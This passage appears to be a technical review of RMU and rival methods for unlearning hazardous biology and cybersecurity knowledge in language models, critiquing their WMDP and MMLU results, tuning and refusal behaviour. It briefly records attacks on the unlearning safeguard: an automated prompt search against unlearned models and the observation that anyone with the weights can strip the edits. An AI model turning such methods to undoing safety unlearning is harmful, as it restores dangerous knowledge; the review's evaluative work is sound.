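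- **Refusal Clamp** watches ten features and, when one passes a small threshold, sets a separate feature associated with refusing to −500.

They combined forgetting and retention in one score, which they call alignment. For each benchmark, they computed the share of above-chance accuracy that the modified model kept:

$$R = \min\left(1, \frac{\text{after} - 25}{\text{before} - 25}\right), \qquad \text{alignment} = R_{\text{MMLU}} \times (1 - R_{\text{WMDP}})$$

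RMU kept 6.5 of 33.6 above-chance points on biology, so $R_{\text{WMDP}}$ is 0.19. It lost nothing on MMLU, and its alignment score is 0.81.

| Gemma-2-2B | WMDP biology | MMLU subjects | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.6 | 57.1 | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5 | 58.3 | 0.807 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9 | 55.2 | 0.796 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2 | 53.5 | 0.823 |

Khoriaty and colleagues claim that Refusal Clamp achieves higher alignment than RMU "with fewer side effects," but their scores don't support either claim very well. Refusal Clamp leads by only 0.016 on the alignment scale, while the standard error of RMU's biology score is 1.3 points, equivalent to about 0.04 on that scale. Refusal Clamp also had a larger side effect on the MMLU subjects, where it lost 3.6 points and RMU lost none.

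The MMLU questions are also poorly suited to detecting RMU's side effects. The main subjects were high school history and geography, human aging and college computer science, 725 questions in all. Virology and computer security, where RMU did most of its damage to Zephyr, were not included, so the 58.3% is weak evidence about damage to knowledge close to the unlearning target.

Khoriaty and colleagues object that nobody can interpret the changes RMU makes to the weights, and that it takes a lot of computation because it needs gradients. The first objection is fair, but the second is harder to accept, since Gu and colleagues measured about four minutes of training for RMU on two graphics cards, and Khoriaty and colleagues themselves call training and labelling sparse autoencoders slow and expensive. They also point out that anyone with the weights could trivially remove the edits their own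 method makes.

They also acknowledge that they picked their features by comparing hazardous biology with general biology but trained RMU with Wikitext, so RMU had no signal to preserve general biology knowledge. They expect this to give their method a slight advantage on subjects related to biology. They attacked both unlearned models with an automated prompt search on a single question and got only gibberish. They took this as a sign that their attack was too weak, because earlier work had broken established unlearning methods.

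### Steering only selected features

Chen and colleagues criticise RMU for pushing every entry of the hidden state without regard to what it encodes. When hazardous and harmless text share much of their representation, they argue, an indiscriminate push must damage both. Their alternative, SRMU, gives each entry $i$ an importance by comparing its average value on hazardous text, $v_f$, with its average on retain text, $v_r$. The best of the three formulas they tried was

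$$I_i = \log\left(1 + \frac{v_{f,i}}{v_{r,i} + \epsilon}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They rescaled the importances so that the largest was 1, multiplied each by a random sign, and multiplied the result by a coefficient to get the target. The rest of the loss is RMU's.

The word "selective" could mislead here, because the loss pulls entries of low importance toward targets near zero. To leave them unchanged, it would have to use their original values as the targets.

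With Wikitext as the retain set, SRMU scored 28.5% on biology, 25.8% on cybersecurity and 57.1% on MMLU. Compared with RMU, it was 0.3 points lower on biology, 2.2 points lower on cybersecurity and 0.2 points higher on MMLU. Chen and colleagues call this the best overall trade-off, but they report RMU's average WMDP score as 28.4% in one comparison and 29.0% in another. That 0.6-point discrepancy is half of SRMU's 1.2-point lead on the same average.

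The gap between RMU and SRMU is much larger when the retain set comes from the same subject as the forget set. In that setting RMU, as run here, removed only 41% of above-chance accuracy on biology and 19% on cybersecurity, and lost 6.6 points on MMLU. SRMU lowered accuracy to 38.3% on biology and 37.1% on cybersecurity, with a similar MMLU loss of six points. The RMU result fits Li and colleagues' experience that Wikitext worked better than the subject-specific sets.

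Chen and colleagues conclude that RMU's failure in this setting is "structural rather than parametric" because extensive searches didn't fix it. But the search they describe varied only the steering coefficient and kept α at 1,200. When the two kinds of text are hard to tell apart, α is the main factor that keeps the hazardous states from changing, so a search over α or layers would have better tested whether the limit is structural.

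Their experiments with other versions of SRMU give evidence on whether the direction of the target matters. A target of zero, which has no direction, left the model almost unchanged, with WMDP accuracy at 53.9%. Accuracy was nearly the same with random signs (27.2%) as with random entries between 0 and 1 (27.6%), which RMU uses to generate $\mathbf{u}$. This comparison tests Li and colleagues' claim better than fresh draws of $\mathbf{u}$ would, because vectors with random signs don't all point in similar directions.

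One result points the other way. MMLU accuracy fell to 28.8% when every sign was positive and to 24.8% when every sign was negative. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence for their random signs, but they don't say whether they searched for a new coefficient for each version. A coefficient that is too large for a particular direction could cause the same drop.

### What an unlearned model says when it doesn't know

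Gu and colleagues argue that a model that has honestly unlearned a subject should say it doesn't know, and should stick to that when asked again. They asked several versions of Zephyr-7B about 1,200 biology questions from WMDP as open-ended questions and searched the replies for refusals and expressions of uncertainty. If a model refused, they asked whether it really didn't know the answer. They also asked multiple-choice questions with "I don't know" as a fifth option, and varied the layout of the prompt.

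The table gives percentages, except for the third row, which is the standard deviation across prompt layouts of the rate at which the model chose "I don't know".

| | Original | RMU | RMU, then refusal training | RMU, then ReVa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 1.85 | 1.36 | 63.4 | 60.9 |
| Refused and held to it | 1.53 | 0.19 | 26.2 | 45.4 |
| Variation across layouts | 1.1 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 2.2 |
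| MMLU accuracy | 58.5 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 57.6 |

RMU's refusal rate is worse than the original model's, but not meaningfully so, because both rates are below the 2.3% false-positive rate that Gu and colleagues found when they checked their refusal detector against a language model's judgement. RMU's two-round score amounts to about two questions out of 1,200. The safest reading is that neither model ever really refuses, which would make the charge of dishonesty partly a complaint about the original Zephyr. RMU's lack of refusals is unsurprising, because nothing in its loss trains the model to decline.

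How often the unlearned model chose "I don't know" depended heavily on the prompt's layout, which is better evidence against RMU. When Gu and colleagues shuffled the position of that option, the RMU model chose it 18.3% of the time, and it chose an irrelevant sentence put in the same place 15.5% of the time. Guessing among five options would give 20%. The original model distinguished the two better, choosing them 9.9% and 3.7% of the time.

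A model with a low score can also produce fluent nonsense. In one of their examples, the RMU model invented a description of a painkiller that its maker had withdrawn because of heart risks. Someone asking about a medicine could believe that more easily than a string of repeated tokens. Yang and colleagues found that text quality was very poor on a different task, in which models had to forget facts about fictitious authors. A GPT-4o judge graded the RMU models' replies on the forgotten facts below 0.5 out of 10 for five of six Llama and Qwen models, and 1.3 for the sixth. The models scored between 5 and 6.3 before unlearning.

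ReVa, Gu and colleagues' remedy, takes a model that has already been through RMU and trains its hidden states at layer 18 toward a direction extracted from 20 unanswerable questions. Biology accuracy stayed at 30.6%. When a user keeps asking, the refusal rate falls from 64% in the first round to 25% after five, but the refusals last much longer than those from ordinary refusal training. ReVa did not work without RMU. Applied directly to Zephyr, it left biology accuracy at 64.7% and refusals at 2.4%, so RMU's random target caused the forgetting and ReVa added the refusals.

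Gu and colleagues criticize RMU but rank it the best overall of the nine existing methods they tested. The RMU model answered 1,597 general-knowledge questions correctly, against 1,591 for the original model. The NPO and gradient difference models each answered 53 correctly.

### Four newer models

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, ran RMU on four models of seven or eight billion parameters. Their score, S-unlearning, multiplies the above-chance accuracy that a model has left on MMLU by how close it is to chance on WMDP. Written out for accuracies between 0 and 1, on the natural reading of their definition, it is

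$$S = \left(1 - \frac{\text{WMDP} - 0.25}{0.75}\right)\times\frac{\text{MMLU} - 0.25}{0.75}$$

The ceiling depends on the model's MMLU score. A model that scores 60% could reach at most 0.47, and one whose score has fallen to chance gets zero.

| | Original | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
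| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Li and colleagues' own results for Zephyr-7B, a fine-tuned Mistral, would give 0.28 before RMU and 0.40 after if biology and cybersecurity were pooled. These scores match the Mistral figures. On the other three models, RMU barely changed the score.

RMU probably works on more than one family of models, since there is evidence that it works on Llama too. *Beyond Forgetting* tested a close variant of RMU on Llama-3-8B, the previous version, and the results would be a rise from 0.28 to 0.44 on this scale. The same variant had little effect on Qwen2.5-7B, so unlearning may be harder in Qwen.

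The zero for Adaptive RMU on Mistral-7B is more informative because it means that MMLU accuracy fell to chance. Dang and colleagues got the method to work on Mistral-7B at layer 5 with a loss of about four points on MMLU, so the settings used by Atil and colleagues are the likely cause. Atil and colleagues don't report a layer or a coefficient for their RMU runs. They did report a bad result for their own method, which also scored zero on Llama.

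### How a baseline ends up under-tuned

Researchers who propose a method spend weeks with it and know which settings matter. They usually know competing methods less well, and they have less reason to keep tuning one once it scores worse than their own. This can make the comparison unfair even when the researchers act in good faith.

RMU is particularly sensitive to settings borrowed from another model, because a steering coefficient that works on one model can be too small to have much effect on another. Khoriaty and colleagues settled on a coefficient of 400 for Gemma-2-2B, about 60 times the 6.5 used for Zephyr. If an RMU baseline changes neither benchmark score, as with Llama-3.1-8B here, its settings may have been borrowed or poorly chosen.

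The best retain weight, α, can vary as much. Atil and colleagues found that it differed substantially between models and datasets, and their method learns it during training. In their experiments on removing toxic language, α ended at 78 for Mistral and 0.41 for Olmo, a factor of 190. Their loss differs from RMU's, so these values can't be used to set RMU's α, but they illustrate the risk of reusing a value chosen for another model.

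Searching properly for good settings takes time. In *UnlearningSoup*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on *Distinguishable Deletion*, needed up to seven rounds of tuning for an unlearning method, and up to six more after changing the model or dataset. A training run took between 10 and 37 minutes on models of one to three billion parameters. The training loss kept improving steadily while the balance of forgetting and retention got better and then worse, so a researcher has to test the finished model to know whether a setting worked. The study covered methods such as NPO and gradient difference but not RMU, so it is indirect evidence about RMU.

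Chen and colleagues searched the same coefficients for RMU and SRMU, from 1 to 170 in steps of 10, which is fair. Taken literally, that grid runs 1, 11, 21 and so on, so it skips the 6.5 that Li and colleagues used. Chen and colleagues also give a fixed 7.5 for RMU "following prior work", so it is unclear which value produced the reported scores. RMU did well anyway, probably because a range of coefficients works on Zephyr.

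Results also depend on which model from the search a researcher reports. Yang and colleagues' RMU model lost all its biology knowledge, but with a large drop in MMLU accuracy. Most developers would prefer a model that scored a few points higher on biology and seven or eight points higher on MMLU. When two studies each publish a single model per method, a reader can't tell whether one method is weaker or the researchers chose a different trade-off. Khoriaty and colleagues avoid this by plotting the best trade-offs they found for each method across many settings.

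### Use in released models

There appears to be no public report of a developer using RMU on a model it offered to customers. The RMU models in circulation are research copies, such as the Zephyr version that CAIS released and a small Gemma model that an individual trained to forget a sport.

This is only weak evidence that nobody uses RMU, because the companies it was meant for keep their weights private and don't have to describe every step of their fine-tuning.
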